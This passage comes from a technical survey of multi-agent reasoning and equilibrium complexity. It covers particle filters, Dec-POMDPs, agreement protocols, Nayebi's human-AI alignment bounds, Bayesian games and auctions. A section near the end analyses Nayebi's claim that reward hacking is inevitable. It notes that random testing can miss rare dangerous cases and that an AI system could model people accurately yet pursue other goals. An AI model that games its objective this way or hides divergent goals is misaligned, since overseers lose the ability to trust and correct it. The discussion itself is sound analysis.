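Hoang and Low also prove that Ann's loss grows at most in proportion to her error in predicting Ben's action probabilities, but this bound is uninformative even when the error is only one percentage point. With the numbers from this experiment and a long game, it limits her loss to about 55,000 times the error times her largest payoff per turn, or about 550 times that payoff for a one-point error. Since payoffs are discounted by 5 per cent a turn, she could never earn more than 20 times that payoff in total.

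I-POMDP Lite cannot represent a partner that holds a false belief, which is a more serious problem for questions of trust. In the story of the key, it would predict that Ann will go straight to the cupboard. Hoang and Low argue that the approximation is good when both agents have accurate sensors, which covers many driving and robotics tasks. It works poorly for an agent that needs to know what its partner has not noticed or has been led to believe.

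### Sampling the possibilities

If private beliefs matter, Ann can keep a random sample of the possibilities instead of all of them. Robots often track their own position with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a collection of guesses, or particles. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz extend this to modelling other agents with the interactive particle filter. Each particle contains a physical state and a belief Ben might hold. After every turn, Ann follows the steps of the exact update, but only for her particles. For each one, she solves Ben's problem approximately, draws one of his best actions and one new physical state, and makes a copy of the particle for each observation he might have received. If his belief is itself a set of particles, she updates it by running the same procedure on that set. She then weights the copies as in the exact update and draws from them as many particles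 as she had at the start.

In the tiger game, Ann might start with one particle for each position of the tiger, with Ben undecided in both. After a growl from the left, these become four weighted copies, the four rows of the table in the previous section. If she then keeps only two, there is a 72 per cent chance that both place the tiger on the left, which would make her certain of its position when she should be 85 per cent sure. With hundreds of particles, errors of this size are very unlikely.

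A level-1 update with 500 particles took 0.15 seconds and was about 146 times faster than the grid method. At level 2, each of the 500 particles contains another 500, which makes 250,000 at the lower level. That update took 2 minutes 23 seconds and was only about 15 times faster than the grid method. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles for the deeper beliefs, which are less likely to affect Ann's choice.

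They also prove a bound on the payoff a level-1 agent loses through sampling. In a two-turn tiger game with 100 particles, the bound is about 65, while the largest loss they observed was 5.6. With 1,000 particles, the bound falls to about 42 and the observed loss to zero. They could not find a useful bound for deeper nesting. Once Ben's beliefs are also approximate, a small error in one belief can change his predicted action from listening to opening a door, and Ann may then choose the worst possible reply.

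The particle filter does not reduce the curse of history. After four turns of the tiger game, Ann could still hold any of more than 100,000 beliefs. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz therefore also sample the observations she might receive. Sampling cut the time for a four-turn plan from 19 minutes to under 3 and made seven-turn plans possible, whereas the full calculation ran out of memory at five turns. In their drone search problem, it saved almost no time on short plans because there are only three possible observations and the sample usually included most of them.

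### Skipping models that would not change the decision

Ann may not need most of her models of Ben. If no plausible answer to "what does Ben think I will do?" would change her action, she can skip the question. *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality* (Vidal and Durfee, 1995) turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it on a pursuit game in which four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid.

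Each predator starts with a table of its payoffs for every combination of moves. With five moves for each predator and four for the prey, the table has 2,500 entries. At first the predator assumes that the others move at random. It can improve on this by building a payoff table for each of the other three predators, then a table for each predator that those three model, and so on. Four levels require 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 tables.

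Before building a table, the algorithm looks up how agents in similar situations have tended to move. It then estimates the gain from building it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{payoff of the new best action} - \text{payoff of the old action} - \text{cost of the time}$$

Both payoffs use the new prediction of what the others will do. The algorithm builds the table with the largest expected gain and repeats this until no remaining table has a positive expected gain. Vidal and Durfee explain why the algorithm has to recalculate the old action's payoff. If the predator compared its new expected payoff with its old one, it would avoid any reasoning that might lower its expected payoff, even though ignoring a threat does not remove it.

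| Method | Average number of tables built | Average time to catch the prey |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 1 | Never caught |
| Two levels | 4 | 23.4 |
| Three levels | 13 | 22.4 |
| Four levels | 40 | 17.3 |
| Pruned search | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| Each predator simply approaches the prey | None | 42.0 |

The pruned search did almost as well as the full four-level search with about a tenth of the tables. It also caught the prey almost five turns sooner than the two-level search, which built about as many tables. By these figures, the full four-level search is the better choice only if building a table takes less than about 0.2 per cent of the time needed for a move.

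Vidal and Durfee had done part of the work beforehand, however, filling the lookup table by running searches three or four levels deep on random positions. To keep the table small, they grouped about 400 billion possible positions into roughly 3,000 types. They also assumed that all predators calculate payoffs in the same way and that an agent's position determines what it is thinking. An agent with an unusual goal or a false belief would break that assumption, and the algorithm might then skip the model needed to detect the difference.

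### Moving the work to training

A neural network can replace the lookup table. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) train a network at each level to propose goals and beliefs that are likely to explain an agent's behaviour. They then simulate how an agent with those goals and beliefs would plan, and weight each proposal by how well the simulated behaviour fits the observed behaviour. The inference is "amortised" because the computation used for training is spread over all later uses.

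In one of Jha and colleagues' two test domains, Alice wants to put two particular blocks out of ten next to each other, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. Neither knows the other's goal. To identify Bob's goal, an observer has to work out what Bob thinks Alice is trying to do. There are 45 possible pairs of blocks and two possible goals for Bob, which makes 90 hypotheses. Checking 6 hypotheses proposed by the network was about as accurate as checking all 90. The network's guesses about Alice's goal were correct only about 17 per cent of the time, but random guesses would be correct about 2 per cent of the time, and the simulations filtered out the bad proposals. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers replaced the network's proposals with random ones. A different network that predicted Bob's goal directly, without simulation, also did poorly.

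In the other domain, drivers at an intersection have to infer where other cars are going and what their drivers have seen. Using 9 hypotheses worked about as well as using all 72. The advantage over the simpler methods persisted when Jha and colleagues added a fourth car or made one driver inattentive, even though the networks had seen neither change in training.

These figures include only the hypotheses checked after training. Jha and colleagues trained the networks on examples of agents reasoning about one another, which they generated by exact inference in the block game. In the driving game, they reduced the computation needed by using the network for one level to help produce the training data for the next. They tested the method only up to level 2, and the agents it had to interpret planned in much the same way as those in the training data. The inattentive driver is a useful first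 test, but an agent that deliberately behaves unlike anything in the training data would be a harder test.

### What extra depth buys

Reducing the computation needed for deeper reasoning is worthwhile only if deeper reasoning improves predictions. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, examined this with people playing Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips that they need to cross a board. Two proposers each make an offer to a responder, who can accept at most one offer. The proposers can see the responder's chips but not each other's.

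Ficici and Pfeffer fitted models of increasing depth to people's offers and tested them on games not used for fitting. The last column below converts their measure of fit into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the offer a person chose.

| How the model represents a human proposer | Probability given to the actual offer |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 2.4% |
| Weighs the offers without modelling anyone | 5.0% |
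| Also models the responder | 5.8% |
| Also models the other proposer | 6.4% |
| Also models what the other proposer thinks of them | 6.4% |

The last layer added nothing measurable, and with a second group of players the difference was again tiny. Training the deepest model took too much computation, so Ficici and Pfeffer gave it settings from a shallower one. This may have made it slightly worse, but the model one layer shallower started from the same settings and did not improve with further training. The computation grows exponentially with depth because each layer requires calculations for every set of chips the other proposer might hold and every offer that proposer might make with them.

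Software agents based on these models also negotiated with new players. An agent that imitated human proposers, including their reasoning about the other proposer, earned 1,739 points over 45 games, slightly more than the 1,693 that people earned in the same role. An imitator that did not model other players earned 574. Agents that used the models to maximise their own score earned less than the best imitator, between 1,427 and 1,575 points. They made aggressive offers because their model of the responder wrongly predicted that people would accept them, an error that more layers of reasoning about the other proposer could not correct.

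The benefit of extra depth does not always shrink this quickly. In Vidal and Durfee's pursuit game, going from two levels to three saved the predators only one turn, while going from three to four saved about five. These are averages over as few as 20 runs, so the exact savings are uncertain. A likely reason is that all the predators searched to the same depth, whereas the people in Colored Trails apparently did not reason far enough for another level to matter.

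The value of theory of mind also depends on how predictable the environment is. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, simulated a similar version of Colored Trails in which everyone could see all the chips and goals. Their simplest agents had no theory of mind and learned from experience which offers the responder tended to accept. This worked well when the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, so agents with theory of mind gained little. Theory of mind was much more useful when these changed after each game, because past offers were then a poor guide.

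One of their examples shows why. A competitor's offer would raise the responder's score by 55, so a rival proposer has to offer her more than that. An agent with theory of mind can estimate this figure on a board it has never seen, by working out what it would offer in the competitor's place. An agent that relies on experience could estimate it only after playing enough similar games.

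## Agents with a shared goal: private information, communication and agreement

The players in Colored Trails compete, so each has to guess what the others will offer. Members of a team with one shared goal do not have this problem, and they can plan together before they start. Planning for a team can still take far more computation than planning for a single agent, because once the members start acting, each knows things the others do not.

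### Planning for a team that has to split up

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, model such a team as a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. It has the same parts as an ordinary POMDP, except that each agent has its own actions and observations. The current state and the actions of Ann (agent 1) and Ben (agent 2) determine the probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ of each new state and a single reward $R(s, a_1, a_2)$ for the whole team. The actions and the new state determine the probability $O(o_1, o_2 \mid a_1, a_2, s')$ of each pair of observations, of which Ann sees only $o_1$ and Ben sees only $o_2$. The team acts for a fixed number of turns. Ann's plan gives an action for every sequence of observations she might make, and a joint policy consists of one plan for each agent. The planner has to decide whether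 any joint policy earns at least a given reward on average.

Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations, and the team acts three times. Ann acts once before observing anything, once after one observation and once after two. She knows her own past actions from her plan, so only her observations need counting. Her plan must cover 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so she has $2^7$ = 128 possible plans, and so does Ben.

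| Turns | Plans for each agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Planning for a team is harder than planning for a single agent, even when the single agent has more plans to choose from. A single planner who saw both agents' observations and chose both actions would have about 4.4 trillion plans for three turns, more than the team has, but it could consider one history at a time. After each history, it could pick the best pair of actions for its belief about the state without considering what it would have done after a different history. It would need memory only for the history it was working on, which is why the single-agent problem is in PSPACE.

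Ann's choices do not separate in this way, because her best action after a particular observation depends on what Ben will do, which depends on what he has seen. Neither agent knows what the other has seen, so each action has to work well on average over all the possibilities. Changing one entry in Ann's plan can therefore change the best entries throughout Ben's. The agents have no common belief from which a planner could work out the next move, so in the worst case the planner has to compare whole pairs of plans, and a single pair may be exponentially long.

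Bernstein and colleagues prove that this raises the problem from PSPACE-complete to NEXP-complete, even with only two agents and fewer turns than states. Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle has a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares and a set of tile types, with rules about which types may lie next to each other. The game picks two squares at random and shows one to Ann and the other to Ben, and each names a tile type. They lose a point if they name different types for the same square, types that do not fit on neighbouring squares, or the wrong type for the top left corner. Neither knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of never losing a point only by agreeing beforehand on a valid tiling of all 1,048,576 squares. Yet the game takes only about 40 turns, because it reveals the positions one binary digit at a time. Deciding whether Ann and Ben can avoid every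 loss means deciding whether a valid tiling exists, which is NEXP-complete.

So no fast method solves every Dec-POMDP, and Bernstein and colleagues expect exact methods to take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The table shows this kind of growth, with each extra turn more than squaring the number of joint policies. Approximating the best joint policy may not be any easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) cites a proof that it is just as hard, even when the agents' observations would together reveal the whole state.

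A planner can recover a shared belief by extending it to cover the agents' private histories, but this makes the belief much larger. Garrido-Merchán describes an exact translation of a Dec-POMDP into a single-agent problem over "occupancy states", each of which gives a probability to every combination of a world state and the agents' private histories. If two agents each receive one of two possible observations per turn, ten turns produce more than a million combinations of histories for every world state. The planner also has to know all the transition and observation probabilities, so agents that are still learning how their world works cannot use the method directly.

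### Teams that are easier to plan for

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for features that make the problem easier. In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but cannot see the other, and its attempts to move sometimes fail.

Each robot's movement and observations depend only on its own position and action, so the robots have independent transitions and independent observations. Their combined observations also reveal the whole state. Under these three conditions, a robot's best move depends only on its position and how much time has passed, because its route gives it no information about the other robot. On a four-by-four grid with ten turns, a plan is then a table of 160 entries, whereas a plan that depended on the route might have to cover about a trillion sequences of positions. Because the plans are short, a computer can check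 a proposed pair in polynomial time, and the problem is only NP-complete.

If there is also a single meeting point and every move carries the same penalty, the problem is in P, since each robot takes its own quickest route. With several possible meeting points, it stays in P as long as neither robot would ever gain by switching to a different point on the way. Without independence, a shared destination does not make the problem easier, and planning for a goal-directed team is in general still NEXP-complete.

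Small changes can remove the independence. If both robots can push the same obstacle, one robot's movement may depend on what the other does. If they carry flashlights, what one robot sees may depend on where the other shines its light. Goldman and Zilberstein also leave open whether independence makes the problem easier when part of the state is hidden from both agents.

### Free messages and costly ones

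Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add a round of messages to every turn. They prove that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward and a message can carry a whole observation, no policy does better than truthfully sharing every observation. Suppose the team uses another policy, under which Ben sometimes keeps quiet or lies. If he reports exactly what he saw, Ann can work out what he would have said under the old policy and act as she would have then, so full sharing does at least as well.

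Once the agents have shared all their observations, they hold the same belief, and one planner can choose actions for the whole team. This lowers the problem's complexity from NEXP to PSPACE, or to P if the pooled observations reveal the state. In the tiling game, each agent could describe its square to the other in 20 bits. They would then only have to find tiles that suit those two squares, rather than plan for the whole floor.

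| What the agents observe | Messages | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | Any | P-complete |
| None of them sees anything | Any | NP-complete |
| Each sees something different | None, or at a cost | NEXP-complete |
| Each sees something different | Free | PSPACE-complete |
| Each sees something different, and together they see the whole state | Free | P-complete |

Planning for a team is easier when its agents observe nothing than when each observes something, because agents without observations can follow a fixed list of actions. Planning is hardest when the agents know different things.

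When sending messages carries a penalty, the worst case is again NEXP-complete. The penalty may be too high for messages to be worth sending, and the team then faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein suggest that the penalty could represent bandwidth, the risk of revealing information to competitors or the computation needed to compose a message. Agents can also communicate through their actions, for example by agreeing beforehand that a robot seen at a certain place means "meet at the lander". In the classes of problem that Goldman and Zilberstein studied, neither kind of communication changed the worst-case complexity, although both could improve the team's results.

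The argument for full sharing also depends on the shared reward. In the two-agent service described earlier, an agent does best if its partner chooses quality 7 and it chooses 6. It would therefore announce 7 whatever it intended to do, so its partner has no reason to believe the announcement. Because the partner has to model the sender's motives before it can use the message, free communication no longer removes the need for modelling.

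### How long honest agents need to agree

Sharing every observation may take a very long time, but agents often need to agree on only one number, such as the probability that a plan will work. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational agents cannot "agree to disagree" if they have a common prior, meaning they assigned the same probabilities before either learned anything private. If each knows the other's current estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on, the estimates must be equal. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson calculated how long two such agents must talk to reach agreement.

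In the simplest conversation, the agents take turns announcing their current estimates. Suppose that Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and score it 1 or 0. They want to estimate two thirds of Ann's score plus one third of Ben's. Ann has a 1 and Ben has a 0. Each gives the other's coin an even chance of scoring 1, so Ann's estimate is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.33. When Ann announces 0.83, Ben realises that she has a 1 and moves to 0.67. When he announces 0.67, Ann realises that he has a 0 and moves to 0.67 too.

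Before Ben replied, Ann knew that his new estimate would be either 0.67 or 1, and these average to her own 0.83. In general, after announcing an estimate, a rational agent should expect the other's new estimate to match it on average. If Ben thinks something has a 5 per cent chance and Ann tells him 90 per cent, she should expect his new estimate to be 90 per cent on average. Aaronson notes how different this is from human conversation.

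Aaronson counts the agents as agreeing if their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ, and proves that they reach this point after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon^2}$$

messages. The proof follows the average of the squared estimate, taken over everything the agents might privately know. Let *A* be the estimate Ann announces and *B* Ben's estimate after hearing it. Because Ben now has the information in her estimate as well as his own,

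$$\mathbb{E}[B^2] - \mathbb{E}[A^2] = \mathbb{E}[(B - A)^2].$$

In the coin example, the average square rises from 0.361 to 0.389. The increase is the square of one sixth, the gap between the two estimates after Ann's announcement. Until the agents agree, each message raises the average square by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their average square cannot exceed 1, and the agents must agree within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

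To agree within 0.1 at least 90 per cent of the time, the agents need at most 1,000 messages, however many facts each of them knows. They can also send "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers, although the limit Aaronson proves for these messages is about 3,000 times higher. In one of his examples, announcing estimates takes almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages, while a different protocol needs only two short ones.

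Agents can agree on an estimate that is wrong. For example, two agents that ignored their evidence and both guessed one half would agree at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two open questions: when the agreed estimate is approximately correct, and when agents can reach it with little computation.

The computation is difficult because Ann can learn from Ben's number only if she knows what he would have said in every other possible situation. In Aaronson's procedure, agents with limited computing power estimate this by sampling and add random noise to their messages. Without the noise, Ann would have to calculate an estimate very close to the border between "medium" and "high" almost exactly before she knew which word to send. The amount of sampling does not grow with the amount of information the agents have, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, and Aaronson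 calls the procedure "still not practical". He nevertheless concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that differences in priors deserve more attention.

### Many agents, many tasks and no common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, as a problem of reaching agreement, without assuming a common prior. The model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* tasks. Each task has up to *D* possible states and a function that scores each state between 0 and 1, for example by how harmful a reply would be. The agents agree if, for every task and every pair of agents, the pair's expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. The distance between the agents' priors is ν, which is 0 if they have a common prior.

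| Method of reaching agreement | Communication, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any method | At least $MN^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits in the worst case |
| Methods that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | At least $MN^2(\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits in the worst case |
| Methods that first construct a common prior in a standard way, with each bit shifting beliefs by a limited amount | At least $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits in the worst case |
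| Nayebi's own method | At most $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages |

In Nayebi's method, the agents first exchange messages until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior, which takes up to about $N^2D$ messages per task. They then use Aaronson's method. The first stage makes the number of messages depend on the number of states, which did not matter in Aaronson's result. Even a task described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states.

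These limits assume unlimited computing power. Agents with limited power have to sample what the others might know and what they would then have said. The possibilities branch at every message, so the work multiplies. With 100 branches per message, ten messages require $10^{20}$ samples. Nayebi proves that such agents still reach agreement, even when messages contain noise of a suitable kind, but the limit on how long this takes is exponential in both *N* and *D*. Deliberately disguised messages remain an open problem.

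In Nayebi's example, two agents with one task and a common prior only have to agree to within one half, at least half the time, while behaving somewhat like ideal reasoners. The formula allows for about $10^{10^{13.28}}$ sampling and scoring steps, a number with around 19 trillion digits. If the same two agents had unlimited computing power, Aaronson's formula would give a limit of eight messages.

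The enormous number is an upper limit for one method, so the agents may need fewer steps. Much of its size comes from applying a formula for large groups to a pair. The formula has $N^{21}$ in an exponent, and $N^{21}$ is about two million even when $N$ is 2.

### From the bounds to real alignment

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, because if agreement is hard for ideal, honest reasoners, it can only be harder for real people and AI systems. But the lower bounds, though they assume ideal agents, are for the worst possible tasks and priors. Real values might be much easier to agree on, for example if agreement on one of them settles many others.

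The bound that applies to every method is also small when the number of values is moderate. With 100 values, ten agents, ε of 0.01 and a constant factor of 1, it is about 66,000 bits, or roughly three pages of plain text. It becomes prohibitive only if the number of values is enormous, for instance if every possible state needs its own objective. Training on human writing could supply much of this information before any conversation starts.

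The growth with the square of the number of agents is less certain than the growth with the number of tasks. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, derives the general bound by giving the agents a uniform common prior and adding up what every pair must exchange. This can count the same information more than once. For example, if ten agents each have a private number and want to agree on the average, nine can send theirs to the tenth, who sends the average back to each of them. That takes 18 messages, although there are 45 pairs.

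Nayebi's claim that reward hacking (scoring well on a measured objective in ways its designers did not intend) is "globally inevitable" rests mainly on rare events. If two agents' priors differ only by a small amount ν, a method that relies on sampling may need about 1/ν samples to detect the difference. Nayebi makes the number of samples grow exponentially with the number of states, D, by making the difference as small as $e^{-D}$. With 1,000 states, the method would need about $10^{434}$ samples. If the agents instead disagreed about one of 1,000 equally likely states, about 1,000 samples would be enough. The result shows that random testing can miss a rare and dangerous case, but not that an AI system will find and exploit that case, or that testers who search for it deliberately will also miss it.

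Agreement also differs from alignment. An AI system could estimate people's scores perfectly and still pursue something else. A system that stops and asks before doing anything unusual may be safe without agreeing with anyone about most possible states.

Nayebi describes several conditions that make agreement easier to reach. A common prior removes the part of the time limit that is exponential in *D*, but the rest still grows exponentially with the accuracy the agents require. A short list of objectives reduces *M*, and methods that use the structure of a task or focus on its most dangerous states do not have to cover all of *D*. Agents may also only need to agree on which action is best. If Ann gives a plan a 60 per cent chance of success, Ben gives it 90, and both give the alternative 30, they can choose the plan without agreeing on how likely it is to succeed.

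## Finding an equilibrium when players are uncertain or computationally limited

Agents with different goals cannot simply pool what they know, so each still has to predict the other. An I-POMDP agent makes this manageable by limiting how many levels of nested beliefs it models. In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi found a way to include every level without writing them out.

### One table in place of a tower of beliefs

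Harsanyi imagined that chance first draws a type for each player from a table of probabilities that everyone knows, called the common prior. Each player then sees only their own type.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each be strong or weak. The table gives probability 0.4 to both being strong, 0.4 to both being weak and 0.1 to each mixed case. If Ann is strong, she gives Ben a 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 chance of being strong. A strong Ben would give her the same chance, while a weak Ben would give her only a 0.2 chance. So she expects him to put the chance that she is strong at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. At the next layer, she expects him to expect her to put the chance that he is strong at 0.608. Every deeper layer can be calculated from the same four probabilities.

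A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, each giving an action for every type of one player, such that no type of any player gains by changing its action. For Ann this means that for each of her types $t_A$ and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{t_B} P(t_B \mid t_A)\, u_A\big(t_A, s_A(t_A), s_B(t_B)\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{t_B} P(t_B \mid t_A)\, u_A\big(t_A, a, s_B(t_B)\big)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two plans and $u_A$ is her payoff. Harsanyi proved that every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium if the players share the prior and this is common knowledge, as Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) recount in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*.

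Someone has to specify the table, though, and two AI systems from different developers have no obvious reason to share a prior. A short list of types may also leave out the partner an agent actually meets. Mertens and Zamir showed in 1985 that one enormous space of types can hold every possible hierarchy of beliefs, but Garrido-Merchán notes that this space cannot be represented in practice, so a designer still has to choose which types to include.

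### A two-type game by hand

In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and the incumbent decides whether to fight or share it. Let Ben be the newcomer and Ann the incumbent. Ben is strong with probability 0.6, and only he knows whether he is. The payoffs are (Ben's first):

| | Ann fights | Ann shares |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Ben enters | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Weak Ben enters | −2, 2 | 2, 1 |
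| Ben stays out | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

A strong Ben should enter whatever Ann does. A weak Ben should enter only if he expects her to share. If both types enter, Ann learns nothing about Ben's type from seeing him arrive. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 to her and sharing is worth 1, so she shares, and the weak Ben was right to enter. This is the only pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. The weak Ben earns 2 because strong newcomers are common enough that Ann does better by sharing than by fighting.

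If both types of Ben enter, Ann does better by fighting only when the chance that Ben is strong is below one third. Suppose it is 0.2. Ann then fights, so a weak Ben does better by staying out. But if only a strong Ben enters, Ann shares, so a weak Ben does better by entering, and there is no pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, a weak Ben enters half the time and Ann fights half the time. Weak entrants are then twice as common as strong ones, which gives Ann an expected payoff of 1 whether she fights or shares, while a weak Ben averages 0 whether he enters or not.

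### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Ben has four pure plans in this game and Ann has two, so anyone can check all eight combinations. With 30 types and two actions, Ben would have more than a billion plans. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always tell whether a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium exists. This holds even for two players with identical roles and a prior that makes every pair of types equally likely.

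Their proof turns a covering problem into a game. A city wants to protect all its districts with ten fire stations, and each possible station covers a known list of districts. In the game, each of two players has ten equally likely types and chooses a station or a district for each type to name. If both players name stations, they get 1 each. A player who names a district earns 3 if the other player's station does not cover it and loses 30 if it does. If some ten stations cover the whole city, each player can assign one of them to each type. A player who named a district would then face a station that covers it at least one time in ten and average at most 0.1 × (−30) + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3, so both players are better off naming stations. If no ten stations are enough, one player can always name a district that the other has missed. The other then earns more by switching to a station that covers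 it, and the players never settle on fixed choices.

Allowing players to randomise guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but they may still be unable to find it. A Bayesian game in which every player has one type is an ordinary game, so finding an equilibrium of a Bayesian game is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for four or more players, and others soon extended the proof to three. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), by Chen, Deng and Teng, proved it for two.

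For cooperation, whether a good equilibrium exists may matter more. Conitzer and Sandholm turn any logical formula into a two-player game with a safe option. If some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true, the game has an equilibrium in which both players get 1. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe and get 0. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard. In a later version, Conitzer and Sandholm add that, unless P = NP, no fast method can even approximate the best value of certain equilibrium properties.

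### Approximate equilibria

Players might accept an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than ε by switching strategies. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a simple method achieves an ε of one half. Ann picks any action, Ben picks his best reply to it, and Ann finds her best reply to Ben's choice. She then plays each of her two actions half the time. Each player is doing as well as possible at least half the time, so neither can gain more than one half on average.

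The best polynomial-time method that *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč, 2011) cites finds an approximate equilibrium with ε of about 0.34, meaning that no player can gain more than that by switching strategies when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This is too coarse to be useful for the prisoner's dilemma. On the same scale, betraying a cooperative partner gains a player only 0.25, so mutual cooperation already counts as an approximate equilibrium.

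For any fixed ε, a search can find an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent in the running time grows with the logarithm of the game's size. This works because each player needs to randomise over only about $\log n / \varepsilon^2$ of their *n* actions. The search is still very slow with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, because the exponent is then about 690, ignoring constant factors, and the number of cases to check has about 2,000 digits.

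A similar method by Austrin and colleagues finds an approximate pure equilibrium of a Bayesian game in quasi-polynomial time if an exact one exists and the players' types are independent, meaning that Ann can't infer anything about Ben's type from her own. If types can be correlated, finding an approximate pure equilibrium is NP-hard for ε = 0.004, even when an exact one exists. Types are often correlated in practice. For example, two systems trained on similar data are likely to share quirks.

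### When predicting everyone is not enough

A bidder in an auction can know exactly how everyone else will behave and still struggle to choose a bid. *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity* (Cai and Papadimitriou, 2014) considers a seller who auctions many items separately but at the same time. The highest bidder for each item wins it and pays the second-highest bid. Finding an equilibrium in this auction is hard for PP, a class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of all candidate solutions work, such as whether more than half of all seating plans for a dinner keep enemies apart.

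In Cai and Papadimitriou's construction, most bidders want one item each and bid either about 1 or about 3 with equal probability. One bidder wants combinations of items and does best to buy the cheap ones. With 20 such items, it could end up with any of about a million sets. Whether it should also buy one last item depends on whether more than half of these sets satisfy a logical formula. They conclude that finding the best bid, or even checking that a bid is best, is PP-hard when the bidder already knows every other bidder's strategy.

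However, the loss from getting this wrong can be tiny. With 20 items, the wrong choice about the last item may cost the bidder less than a billionth of what a cheap item is worth. When more is at stake, the bidder can estimate the answer by sampling. The paper's second result is more damaging, because it shows that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard even if bidders tolerate some fixed loss.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when only one item is for sale. According to *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021), the problem is PPAD-complete when the winner pays its own bid and bidders may have different priors. This result does not establish what happens when bidders learn by trial and error. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) treats whether learning algorithms converge as a separate question from computational complexity.

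### Correlated equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium is much easier when players can take advice from a shared signal. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow bridge. They collide if both cross and make no progress if both wait. A traffic light that gives one of them green at random solves this, because the robot with the green light knows the other has a red one and does best to go. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, in which a signal privately recommends an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation.

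A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, will find one. With 1,000 actions per player, the unknowns are the probabilities of a million action pairs, and the program has about two million conditions of the form "a player told to do this would not gain by doing that". Each condition is a simple weighted sum. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium are harder because the players randomise independently, so the program would have to multiply their unknown probabilities together. (Finding the best strategy to commit to in advance is also polynomial for two players without private types, and NP-hard when the other player has several.)

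In the prisoner's dilemma, the signal doesn't help the players cooperate. Ann does better by defecting whatever signal Ben receives, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. To cooperate, the players need some way to make defecting now hurt the defector later.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Cooperating earns 3 a round. Defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every later round. If each player values the next round at a fraction *d* of the current one, cooperation is an equilibrium when

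$$\frac{3}{1-d} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{d}{1-d}$$

which holds whenever *d* is at least one third.

The folk theorem generalises this to any repeated game. Players agree on a schedule of moves, and if anyone departs from it, the others punish that player from then on. The punishment can push a player's payoff down to the most they can guarantee themselves when everyone else is working against them. If the players are patient enough, any schedule that gives everyone more than this is an equilibrium. Because there are so many equilibria, game theorists expected that finding one would be easy, and for two players it is. To punish Ben, Ann needs a strategy that keeps his payoff as low as possible however he responds, and she can find one with a linear program.

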